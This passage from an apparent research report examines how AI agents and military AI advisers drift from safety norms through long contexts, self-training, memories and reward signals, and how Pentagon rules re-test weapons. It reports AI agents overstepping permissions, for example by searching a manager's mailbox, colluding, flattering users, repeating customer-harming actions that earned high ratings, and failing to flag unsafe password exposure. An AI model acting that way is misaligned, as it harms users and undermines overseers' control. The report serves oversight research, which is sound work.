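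Other experiments suggest the answer depends on the situation. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) describes groups of AI agents in which some held extremist values. In a simulated election, agents built on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus moved sharply toward the extremists in the first round and had settled by the second. Agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved almost as far but then largely moved back, and the average shift among the non-extremists fell from 2.46 to 0.74. In a simulated financial crisis, though, the shift grew in every round until the experiment ended after the fifth.

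Some failures in long tasks are sudden. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes simulated businesses in which AI agents usually made a profit, but every model had some runs that collapsed into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. The collapses had no clear connection to the context filling up. An average over many runs could therefore show a smooth decline even if most agents did well throughout and a few failed suddenly.

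### What reminders can fix

Reminders work best when the agent has lost the rule. Chen's software kept the rules out of the summary process and put them back into the context after each compaction. This reduced violations to zero in all seven models and used about 47 tokens (the word fragments that models read). Putting a rule in the protected system message, which the software does not summarize, also prevented the loss. Gamage also found that repeating the rules before the point where compliance usually failed restored it without retraining.

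Dongre and colleagues got more modest results from restating the goal. In their customer-service conversations, it reduced average divergence by 6 to 12 percent in three models, and another model that graded the replies rated them higher. Their estimates of the long-run level are less convincing. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the lower level of 17.6 with reminders depends on a fitted b of −2.44. With any b below −2, the divergence would swing more and more widely around 17.6 instead of settling there. For LLaMA-3.1-70B, the estimate rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7.

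Reminding an agent of a rule may help less when the agent still has the rule but follows a bad example anyway. The agents that inherited GPT-4o-mini's record had the correct goal in their instructions throughout. Menon and colleagues made those instructions more explicit, which solved the problem for GPT-5-mini but changed little for most of the other models. For those models, removing the bad example might work better than repeating the rule.

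### Changes of character in long conversations

Language models can also drift away from the helpful character that their developers trained them to have. In *The Assistant Axis*, a project run partly at Anthropic, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this drift in the models' activations, the internal numbers a model produces as it writes. They recorded activations while three open models played 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and while the models answered as themselves. They then averaged each set and took the difference to get a direction, the "assistant axis", along which they could measure how far each reply was from the model's usual character.

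The researchers then ran conversations of up to 15 turns in which another AI played the user. The models stayed close to their usual character when the user wanted help with coding or writing, but moved away from it when the user described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own consciousness. In one such conversation, Llama 3.3 encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Models that were further from the assistant end were more likely to answer harmful requests, though the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). Preventing the activations from moving too far along the axis reduced harmful answers to one set of manipulative prompts by nearly 60 percent without reducing the models' abilities.

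The content of the user's latest message predicted where the model's next reply would fall on the axis, but barely predicted how far the model would move from its previous position. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's character depends mostly on what it has just read rather than on where it was before. If so, a few ordinary technical requests could reverse this kind of drift, as they did in one of their examples. A soldier who has come to accept abuse seems much harder to bring back. But in a real operation, the standards of the people writing to the model might also be slipping, and their messages would then keep pushing it in the same direction.

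Technical requests kept the models stable, and military planning consists largely of such requests. But it can also involve grief, fear and anger, and the researchers did not test conversations about war. The lack of a human partner may also affect stability. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Li, Liu and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

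### Newer and more capable models

The three models in the assistant-axis study were not among the most capable even when it appeared, and the newest models in the other experiments, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are no longer the strongest available. The trend from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.1 in the investment test is encouraging, since the newer model resisted both direct pressure and a bad record, but other kinds of misconduct may not decline in the same way.

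In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that more capable models overstepped their permissions more often. They tested 13 models on 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and an unauthorized shortcut. In one example, an agent that only had to draft an email also searched a manager's mailbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92 percent of the tasks and overstepped in 57 percent of its runs. Llama-4-Maverick overstepped in only 3 percent, but it completed just 27 percent of the tasks, so it may have overstepped less mostly because it did less. The shortcuts were usually unnecessary, because on 86 percent of the tasks at least one run succeeded without them. The researchers designed the tasks to tempt the agents, so the rates of overstepping will be higher than in ordinary use.

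Despite the name, most of this is not norm drift. The agents usually overstepped early, by collecting more data than they needed. Fewer violations came later, when agents expanded the task or continued after it ended. An army could detect the early kind with a short test before using a system. To detect drift that depends on a long record, it would need tests about as long as its operations, or tests that start from records of real operations.

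## Experiments and one public case of AI systems learning from use

Changes to an AI system's weights or saved memories carry over into new sessions, unlike drift within a single context, so a change from one week can affect every later week. Most of the evidence about these changes comes from agents that write code, answer customers or run errands on a computer. None of the studies cited here trained a system on military or combat data.

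### Training on harmless problems

*Your Agent May Misevolve* compares agents before and after they improve themselves by retraining the model, saving memories, building tools or rearranging their workflow (the steps by which one or more models handle a task). The main retraining test used Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model generates coding problems, attempts to solve them and is rewarded when a program confirms the answer. The researchers gave four versions of the Qwen2.5 model 400 harmful requests before and after this training. They also gave the two coding versions 160 requests for malicious software.

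| Model | Safe answers to harmful requests | Refusals to write malicious software |
|---|---|---|
| 7B general | 64.0% → 59.5% | not tested |
| 14B general | 64.8% → 57.0% | not tested |
| 7B coding | 70.5% → 63.5% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| 14B coding | 66.5% → 60.8% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

The researchers examined the training data and found ordinary coding problems with nothing explicitly unsafe. They then trained the original 7B coding model to imitate the correct solutions, without rewards. This version gave safe answers 52.25 percent of the time, less often than the version that learned from rewards. The researchers suspect that pushing a model hard toward one kind of success overwrites shallow safety training. That is plausible, but they changed the training method without measuring the pressure, and tried this on only one model. The result distinguishes the problem from the broad misbehavior that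 narrow training on insecure code can cause, because in that case researchers chose harmful examples.

Screening the data would therefore not have prevented the decline. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) likewise notes that filters can remove explicitly harmful examples but tend to miss harmless-looking ones that weaken safety. An officer could read every example before a monthly update of the hypothetical targeting adviser, find them all lawful, and still approve an update that made the adviser less likely to refuse an unlawful request.

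Estimates of how fast safety declines differ. In the Absolute-Zero runs, it fell gradually over 200 training steps. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which ordinary instruction data sharply reduced refusals within five steps and 100 harmless examples were enough to damage safety. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) treats every round of fine-tuning as a new risk to safety, so an army that retrained its model monthly would take that risk twelve times a year.

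Some of the apparent loss of safety may be a gain in skill. SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer and trains on its own failures, completed 39.5 percent of unsafe tasks before training and 55.3 percent afterwards. Its success on ordinary tasks in one code editor also rose, from 13.0 to 40.5 percent, and an agent that can finish more tasks can finish more harmful ones. But the trained agent also attempted more unsafe tasks. For example, it refused to add a horrific picture to a video to frighten viewers before training, but added it afterwards.

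### Stored experience and lost refusals

Memory had a larger effect in one test, although the model's weights never changed. After three rounds of repairing software and saving the strategies that worked, SE-Agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, refused 54.4 percent of requests to write malicious software, down from 99.4 percent. It succeeded in writing the malicious software 20.6 percent of the time, up from 0.6 percent.

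*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* found a similar decline in seven models whose memories came only from harmless web and household tasks. GPT-4o carried out 37 percent of harmful browser requests without memories and 51 percent with them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 17 to 22 percent. When the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, the rates were 38 and 17 percent respectively, so the increases came from the memories' content rather than the longer context. A record of finished tasks gives an agent many examples of how to proceed and none of declining. Storing refusals as well limited the decline in safety, but the agents then refused too often and did worse on harmless tasks.

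Learning from user ratings can make an AI system's behavior worse. *Your Agent May Misevolve* tested models on 40 invented cases in which their memories showed high ratings for past actions that had harmed the customer or the company. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated such actions in 39 cases and GPT-5 in 14. No model did so without the memories. In one case, a patient had a bullet wound, and the records showed that reassurance earned better ratings than sending people to hospital. Gemini suggested deep breathing. Claude Sonnet 4 told the patient to call an ambulance and explained that the low ratings for hospital visits probably came from people who had not needed to go.

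The change can also be sudden. In a simulation of 100 customer service rounds, an agent behaved safely until about round 60, after it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From then on it associated refunds with good ratings. A single rewarded breach seems to have been enough, though the exact timing is uncertain because the researchers followed only one model and asked it ten test questions at a time. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that memory can become "silently authoritative" in this way, because a system reuses a passing event as if it were established knowledge.

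The evidence on workflows and tools is more mixed. After 20 rounds of tuning for coding accuracy, a group of agents refused 5.6 percent of requests for malicious software, down from 36.3 percent. The final workflow looked harmless because it just produced three answers and chose one, but the selection step preferred detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request was often the most dangerous. In the tool tests, agents that built a tool for one job and reused it for another acted unsafely in 65.5 percent of cases on average. The researchers did not run the same jobs without the saved tools, so this may reflect ordinary carelessness rather than a decline in safety.

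### When breaking a habit pays

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when experience rewards an agent for abandoning what its training taught. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use a coding tool on maths problems, then showed it a growing record of its own choices and rewards. The model lost 0.7 points for using the tool and 0.2 for reasoning without it. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. On easy problems it could solve either way, the model therefore gained 1.0 points without the tool and 0.5 with it. On hard problems, using the tool increased the expected reward if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points.

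After five rounds of easy problems, the version trained by reinforcement learning used the tool on 17.2 percent of hard problems, down from 57.3 percent. Its accuracy on them fell from 59.2 to 45.2 percent, while the accuracy of the version without the extra training fell only from 54.8 to 50.3 percent. Using the tool less was reasonable for easy problems but a mistake for hard ones. A targeting adviser could similarly stop checking a second source after a quiet month in which it always agreed with the first.

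In another test, eight agents chose whether to collude. Colluders increased their money by 20 percent if enough agents joined and lost 20 percent otherwise, while the others kept what they had. Training had cut the collusion rate from 76.8 to 35.7 percent when success needed four colluders, but the rate rose again over three rounds. In one run, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When success needed six or eight colluders, early attempts failed and collusion often almost disappeared.

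If soldiers respond the same way, a commander's reaction to the first few breaches matters more than his reaction to later ones. But the agents in the published example described their choice as whether to share information, so they may not have seen it as wrongdoing. Training also held up in a third test, in which groups bargained over a value and each agent had to push it in an assigned direction. The specially trained agents rarely abandoned their side over six rounds, while violations by GPT-4.1-mini and the original Qwen model increased.

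### Separating memory from a harder workload

It is unclear whether the simulated wars grew deadlier because the models changed or because the fighting did. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *Remembering More, Risking More*, when they ran an email assistant on 1,867 real messages from the energy company Enron as it approached collapse. The assistant broke confidentiality and other safety rules more often over time, but so did a version with no memory, because the messages were becoming more sensitive.

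Al-Tawaha and colleagues saved copies of the memory at regular intervals and tested each copy with the same 40 questions. They counted a violation only if the agent without a memory answered the same question safely. In simulated medical and university offices, violations became more common as memory grew, reaching 30 to 50 percent for designs that searched widely through old records. The rate for a design that used only recent records mostly stayed between 10 and 20 percent. The researchers had picked questions likely to cause trouble, so rates in ordinary use would be lower.

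They also shuffled the order in which the agents had received their past messages, and failures still rose. So the amount of stored material mattered more than its order, unlike at NASA, where standards slipped step by step. Many of the failures were mix-ups, such as using one patient's details in a reply to another, which are hardly a change of standard.

A second experiment with newer models comes closer to norm drift. Each coding assistant had saved a note describing a workflow that exposed passwords, and the researchers then added up to 20,000 tokens of harmless developer notes. Assistants running on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and two other models followed the unsafe workflow more often as the harmless notes accumulated. Opus changed least. GPT-5.4 reached only two of the 20 test tasks (10 percent) on one platform and six (30 percent) on another. The researchers suggest that routine talk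 of settings and services made access to passwords look normal, and that safety instructions carried less weight in a longer record.

### How far the repairs went

*Your Agent May Misevolve* tested simple repairs. The retrained model received a round of safety training on 1,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The agent with memories received an instruction to treat the memories as references, not rules. In the workflow, the step that chose between answers received an instruction to avoid harmful ones.

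| Change | Measure | Before learning | After learning | After repair | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining (7B general model) | Safe answers | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% | 72% |
| Memory | Refusals of malicious-software requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Workflow | Refusals of malicious-software requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

The first row is limited evidence that the repair works. The repair produced 13 more safe answers out of 400 and left the model five short of where it started. Both differences are small enough that they may be partly due to chance. The researchers also chose the model that had lost the least on this test. They did not report repairing the coding models, which had stopped refusing almost all requests for malicious software.

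The instruction about memories also reduced the share of harmful choices in the ratings cases from 71.8 to 51.4 percent. The agent solved 60 percent of 50 software problems with or without the instruction. Clearing the memories should restore the original conduct, because the weights are the same. But it would probably also undo the gain in ability, since the agent solved only 46 percent of the problems before it had memories. Restoring a checkpoint involves the same trade-off.

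Checking each memory when the agent saves it may work better. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) mixed malicious tasks with harmless ones and let agents save procedures for later use. In 15 of 21 combinations of agent and learning method, a saved procedure caused harm in a later session that contained only harmless requests. For example, an agent that had once set up a tool to send private settings files outside the company could do it again when a user asked only for the standard setup. The researchers added a critic that examined each procedure, deleted its unsafe steps and recorded later harm. In one agent, this cut harm in the later session from 21.3 to 4.0 percent. Because an attacker had planted the unsafe procedures, the experiment is better evidence of how a bad practice persists than of how one begins.

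These repairs all depend on a standard that the learning agent did not create. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that safety declined along all four routes. It still treats as open whether a system can stay safe without any human input, which Wang and colleagues tried to settle with their theorem.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model too eager to please. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

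OpenAI retrains its models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score each answer. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had held flattery in check. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

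This can happen without anyone lowering the original standard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and a flattering one scores 0.5, while users rate them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 30 percent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.71 to 0.62. If they make up 50 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. Training then favors the flattering answer, even though the main signal's scores haven't changed.

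Before its release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of those OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured flattery, even though its published rules for its models discouraged it. Its safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tried the model on a small number of users, who liked it, but this trial was a poor check because it relied on the same kind of approval that had helped to cause the problem. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reaction, and later called this the wrong decision.

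After the release, OpenAI watched how people used the model and concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. The day before the withdrawal, a critic quoted in Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI's own rules had a section against sycophancy. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have found hidden instructions telling the model to match the user's "vibe". If those instructions existed, some of the flattery came from the model's context and not its new weights. OpenAI changed the instructions that Sunday night, before it restored the earlier version. Its explanation is an early assessment of several changes it made together, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed.

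The update was a single step, more abrupt than most norm drift, but nobody had decided to abandon the standard. The correction was quick partly because ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users and anyone could publish an odd answer. A military AI adviser would have far fewer users, and secrecy would stop most of them from describing its answers in public. If officers liked being agreed with, their approval would be no better a check than user approval was at OpenAI.

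### Reward signals and permissive commanders

A reward signal that counts results and never records breaches resembles a permissive commander. Suppose engineers give the targeting adviser a point for every strike that officers approve. If it finds ten targets a day with two sources and fifteen with one, training will push it toward one source. If dropping the second source produced no extra approvals, training would neither favor the change nor protect the two-source rule. So the danger is greatest where breaches help to get results. Charles Graner reportedly received praise at Abu Ghraib for results obtained this way.

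In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) gave personal-assistant agents feedback on whether they had completed each task, but never on whether they had done it safely. The agents could rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools, and the researchers compared them with identical agents that could not. In all but one comparison, the agents that learned completed more of the later tasks. They also made safety errors that the fixed agents avoided, such as passing on private information that a task did not require. Because the researchers deliberately searched for cases in which the fixed agent stayed safe, the study shows that the problem occurs but does not measure how common it is.

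The parallel is imperfect because soldiers have to infer from their superiors' silence that nobody will punish them. Retraining raises the probability of whatever behavior earned the reward without any such inference.

Soldiers also have reason to hide their breaches, as the Australian patrols did by planting weapons, because discovery could end their careers and send them to prison. Retraining does not by itself give a model a motive to hide anything, so its breaches should be easier to find in its records. Das and colleagues found that their agents' written reasoning differed when the agents were about to act unsafely, and a monitor that read this reasoning caught unsafe behavior with few false alarms. This advantage could disappear if engineers penalized only the breaches that inspectors discovered, since training would then favor breaches that were hard to detect.

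Even a visible breach has to reach someone who will object, as Joseph Darby did at Abu Ghraib. In the password experiment, none of the assistants flagged its own behavior as unsafe, even though the passwords could be found in its replies, files or logs.

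## How military AI is updated today, and the rules for re-testing it

The experiments on learning from use involved office work, customer service and software, but armies already train AI on data from real combat. Most of this training teaches drones to recognise objects in video, a much narrower job than the hypothetical targeting adviser's. The Pentagon is supposed to be rewriting its main policy on autonomous weapons, which includes rules for checking a weapon after it changes.

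### Battlefield data from Ukraine

In March 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, opened the country's battlefield data to allies who want to train AI for drones. According to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026), the data include millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights, and Ukraine updates them constantly. Partners train their models on a platform that hides sensitive information, and Ukraine hopes to use the results in its own war.

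In September, Britain became the first foreign government with access to Avengers AI Labs, the Ukrainian system for training such models. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reported that the platform holds more than 5 million annotated frames, along with sensor data on millions of detected objects, including tanks, artillery, infantry and drones. Most of the material comes from DELTA, the Ukrainian forces' battle management software. The British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses, especially drones that work when communications are poor or satellite navigation is unavailable. A drone that lost its link would be isolated in flight, because nobody could correct it until the link came back.

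To protect its soldiers, Ukraine anonymizes the data and delays their release, and British companies can't download them. These precautions are sensible in a war, but they mean that an independent researcher would need Ukraine's permission to check what data a model had learned from. The companies will train new versions between missions, so engineers can test each version before anyone flies it.

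### What the images teach

An annotated frame is a picture in which someone has marked and named an object. From many such frames, a model learns what a tank looks like from above, in snow or half hidden by trees. It does not learn whether to attack the tank, and the labels contain very little about whom to spare.

Distinction often depends on facts that a label leaves out. A surrendering soldier may look much like one who is not. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that a person's protected status can change quickly just before a strike. It adds that some objects, unlike tanks or warships, become lawful targets only because of how the enemy uses them, and that recognising that use depends on subtle cues in the surroundings. If a dataset has a label for infantry but none for surrendering infantry, a model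 trained on it has no way to tell them apart.

Training on battlefield images could still make a weapon attack too readily, because drones film mostly where the fighting is. Suppose a blurred shape is four times as likely to come from an army truck as from a civilian one. If army trucks outnumber civilian trucks by nine to one in the training images, the model will put the chance that the shape is an army truck at about 97 percent. In a town where civilian trucks outnumber army trucks by four to one, the true chance is 50 percent. A drone allowed to attack only when the model's estimate is at least 90 percent would attack such shapes within its rules, and half of the trucks it hit would be civilian.

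This is a recognition error, not norm drift, because the 90 percent rule has not changed. But it could grow in a similar way. If annotators base their labels on what pilots believed at the time, the destroyed civilian truck goes back into the dataset as an army truck, and the next version will misidentify similar trucks with even higher confidence.

### AI that advises commanders

Language models that advise commanders are a separate kind of system. *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (Hunder, 2026) reported that Ukraine already uses AI tools in its command systems. Danylo Tsvok, who runs the defence ministry's AI center, wants a single system that would recommend decisions to human commanders at every level, from frontline units to strategic command. The US company Scale AI promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan and carry out multi-step actions, according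 to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out in February 2026, partly over whether the military could use Anthropic's language model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons.

The experiments on long tasks and saved memories apply much more to these advisers than to programs that label tanks. An image recogniser usually processes a few frames at a time and keeps no record of which strikes officers approved, so its behavior changes mainly when engineers retrain it. An adviser can also drift through its context and its notes. Tsvok wants to join weapons and data systems into one network, which would feed recognition errors directly into an adviser's recommendations. An adviser that required two sources might count two cameras running the same recogniser as separate sources, although both would make the same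 mistake.

### The new American command

The United States plans to shorten the time between learning from combat and changing its weapons. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the armed forces' use of drones and robots. He wants soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs to "learn, adapt, and rapidly iterate", with decisions and money closer to frontline units (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each service will set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

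A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained a memo of 30 November with the team's schedule:

- 4 December 2026: send guidance to the forces and direct the services on careers in robotics
- 31 December 2026: confer with Congress about the command's powers
- 7 January 2027: nominate a commander
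- 1 October 2027: reach initial operating capability

The memo adds that if Congress does not legislate, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has.

Putting engineers close to the fighting should help them correct faults quickly, but the people who judge an update may then be the people who most want it. Manekin found that Israeli soldiers invented violent practices to solve problems in their work, and a frontline unit that can change its own software could do something similar without noticing. The risk depends on whether someone outside the unit tests the changes, but the announced plans are mainly about speed.

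### Whether a fielded weapon has drifted

None of these accounts documents norm drift in a fielded weapon, but that is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because outsiders would struggle to detect it. Someone would have to test successive versions of the weapon's software on the same scenes and publish the results. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies its policy on autonomous weapons or which weapons it has reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

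The evidence of change so far concerns how people use such weapons. The ICRC sees a recent trend toward looser limits on where armies use autonomous weapons and what they attack with them. Commanders may have decided on some of this openly, which would make it a rule change rather than drift. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that critics at a September 2026 hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may outpace the people who are supposed to check it. Their warning is not a measurement, but it describes how officers could slip into approving strikes they would once have questioned.

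Some weapons depend heavily on such habits. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still decide whether it attacks, according to Just Security. That restraint depends partly on procedure, so the same drone could behave very differently if operators began approving every target without looking. Ukrainian intelligence describes Russia's V2U drone as able to choose and attack targets with no operator involved, so nobody can object during the attack.

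### What Directive 3000.09 requires after a change

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has chosen. The directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, as a writer for the online magazine War on the Rocks points out. It relies on testing and approval, and several of its rules apply after a weapon enters service:

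- Testers must check later changes to make sure that critical safety features still work.
- They must look for new "operating states", and the Pentagon's test office can order separate tests of each one.
- The service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing.
- If an autonomous weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures become substantially different from what senior officials approved, it needs their approval again, both before development and before fielding.

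The last rule is well suited to catching drift because it compares the weapon with the version officials approved, not with last month's version. But the directive gives no figure for "substantially" and does not define the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that all these weapons must allow. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the levels of judgment were deliberately left undefined because the right level depends on the situation. That is reasonable, but it is hard to show that people have departed from a standard with no fixed meaning.

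The language about operating states fits older software better than a retrained model. A drone might have separate states for searching, tracking and attacking. Retraining could make it move from tracking to attacking on much weaker evidence without adding a state. The general rule about later changes would still call for testing, but a tester who looked only for new states would miss the change.

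Small re-tests can also miss serious changes. Suppose a weapon attacks a protected object in one of every 1,000 test scenes, and retraining doubles that rate. In a re-test of 300 scenes, the retrained version has a 55 percent chance of making no such error. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, testers would need about 24,000 scenes for each version. The directive encourages simulation, which makes such numbers feasible, but engineers have to build the scenes first, and scenes based on earlier fighting may leave out newer problems.

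A deeper weakness is how the directive defines failure. Its monitoring rules are meant to prevent "unintended engagements", which it defines mainly by what commanders and operators intended. A robot that obeyed the Canadian officers' loosened shooting rules in Somalia would have made only intended engagements. The directive separately requires everyone who uses these weapons to obey the law of war. But monitors who looked for gaps between what the weapon did and what its commanders wanted would not notice that both had drifted in the same direction.

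The senior review does not cover semi-autonomous weapons or certain defensive weapons, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since passed a law on notification of these waivers, listed in the AGORA database of AI legislation as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. More importantly, the directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it is unclear whether it covers an AI adviser that only recommends targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that links sensors to strikes as a weapon system in its own right. The case for this is strong, since experiments have found most of the drift in the language models that advisers use.

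### The revision due in September 2026

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year after that. The order came as the Pentagon was pushing to use AI in large operations such as those in Venezuela and Iran, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

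Three months after the deadline, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text. The revision may be late, or the Pentagon may have kept it internal. The 2023 re-testing rules are therefore the latest public ones, and nobody outside the government can say whether the revision will strengthen or weaken them. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex on sensitive issues, so some of the new rules may never become public.

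The memorandum tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to test AI systems rigorously and make sure that people can monitor and correct them. It requires the government to ensure that no company can disable a system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. If an adviser runs on a commercial model, this would stop the supplier from quietly altering the adviser's standards. It would also stop a supplier that noticed drift from withdrawing a bad update on its own authority, as OpenAI did within days with GPT‑4o.

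In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would write the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would require autonomous weapons to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and the Pentagon to collect reports of failures, unintended behavior and near misses in one place. The text largely follows a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Their bill, which the U.S. Senate (2026) released in June, would require personnel to "consistently monitor" deployed autonomous weapons that use AI.

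The records could be especially useful because a log of the evidence behind each recommendation would show when an adviser had begun to rely on a single source. A separate provision would have the Pentagon study whether AI erodes essential military skills, which officers need to notice bad recommendations. But the Arms Control Association judged the bill's path through Congress uncertain, and the House version is less detailed. The Pentagon has also asked to cut the budget of its operational test office by two-thirds. That office directs much of the re-testing under the present directive, so the cut could weaken the rules even if their wording stayed the same.

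### The dispute over speed

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Hegseth a week after the president's order. He argued that a hurried revision could lead to attacks on American or allied troops and on civilians. He also warned that enemies might trick hastily fielded weapons, because one bad incident could lead an ally to close its bases to American forces. He asked for answers by 26 June on how the new directive would prevent such accidents, including those resulting from AI advisers' recommendations, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

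Gallego's concerns are mainly about accidents and sabotage. A weapon could pass every test he has in mind and still drift later, because drift may begin with updates that work as their users hoped. But his question about dedicated staff is directly relevant to drift, since staff assigned to count civilian deaths provide an outside standard for those assigned to destroy targets.

Supporters of faster fielding argue that delay is dangerous too. The memorandum blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed the adoption of AI while competitors moved ahead, and presents AI as a way to make attacks more precise and spare civilians. War on the Rocks adds that American forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, where remotely controlled weapons would be little use. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, by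 two Army officers who work on military law, gives an example from a 2025 symposium in which an enemy puts tires on its tanks and the other side's sensors stop recognising them. If the software update takes weeks, the enemy will have changed its disguise again before the update arrives.

The example is a good argument for updating quickly what a system recognises, because an army that can't teach its drones about the tires will lose battles, and a model that misjudges what it sees may hit the wrong things. It is a much weaker argument for relaxing standards, since nothing about the tires requires an adviser to accept one source instead of two. An army could allow fast updates to recognition and insist on slow, independent review of changes to how much evidence a system needs before recommending an attack. This separation would be imperfect. Retraining on harmless coding problems made models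 less likely to refuse harmful requests, and an update about tires might have similar side effects. A fixed set of automated tests on restraint, run after every update, could catch some of them within hours.

### When learning calls for a new legal review

Legal review checks whether the law permits a weapon, and is separate from testing whether it works as its designers intended. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires countries that have joined the treaty to determine whether the law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The United States has not joined, but its policy requires lawyers to review every new or modified weapon. They ask whether it is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. They can also recommend limits on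 its use.

A drifted adviser could easily pass this review. If retraining lowered its threshold from two sources to one, the adviser would still not cause unnecessary suffering or belong to a prohibited category, and officers could still direct it at military targets. The review would catch the change only if the lawyers had made the two-source rule a condition of their approval.

It is also unclear when retraining should lead to a new review. Under Army rules, soldiers invalidate the original legal opinion if they modify a weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or expected effects. Teaching a drone to recognise tanks with tires on them arguably changes neither. The Lieber Institute's authors want the Army to say at what point retraining on new enemy tactics requires a fresh review. They offer several ways to make reviews faster:

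- Lawyers in the unit could carry out the first review, with final approval higher up.
- Headquarters could review the basic system, and lawyers in the war zone could review changes to it.
- A central board could use AI to sort requests and deal with urgent ones first.

The second proposal would work best against drift if the lawyers compared each change with the basic system rather than the previous version. All three proposals depend on independent reviewers, which the legal reviews of Australian operations in Afghanistan lacked. A lawyer who lives with the unit will hear about more changes than a lawyer in Washington, but may also come to share the unit's view of them.

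### The Red Cross position and the UN talks

The ICRC takes a stricter view. It argues that users can't understand or predict what a weapon will do if machine learning can change how it functions after activation. The weapon could therefore be indiscriminate by nature, which would make it unlawful under existing law. On this view, such a weapon could not pass a review, because it might behave differently by the time anyone used it.

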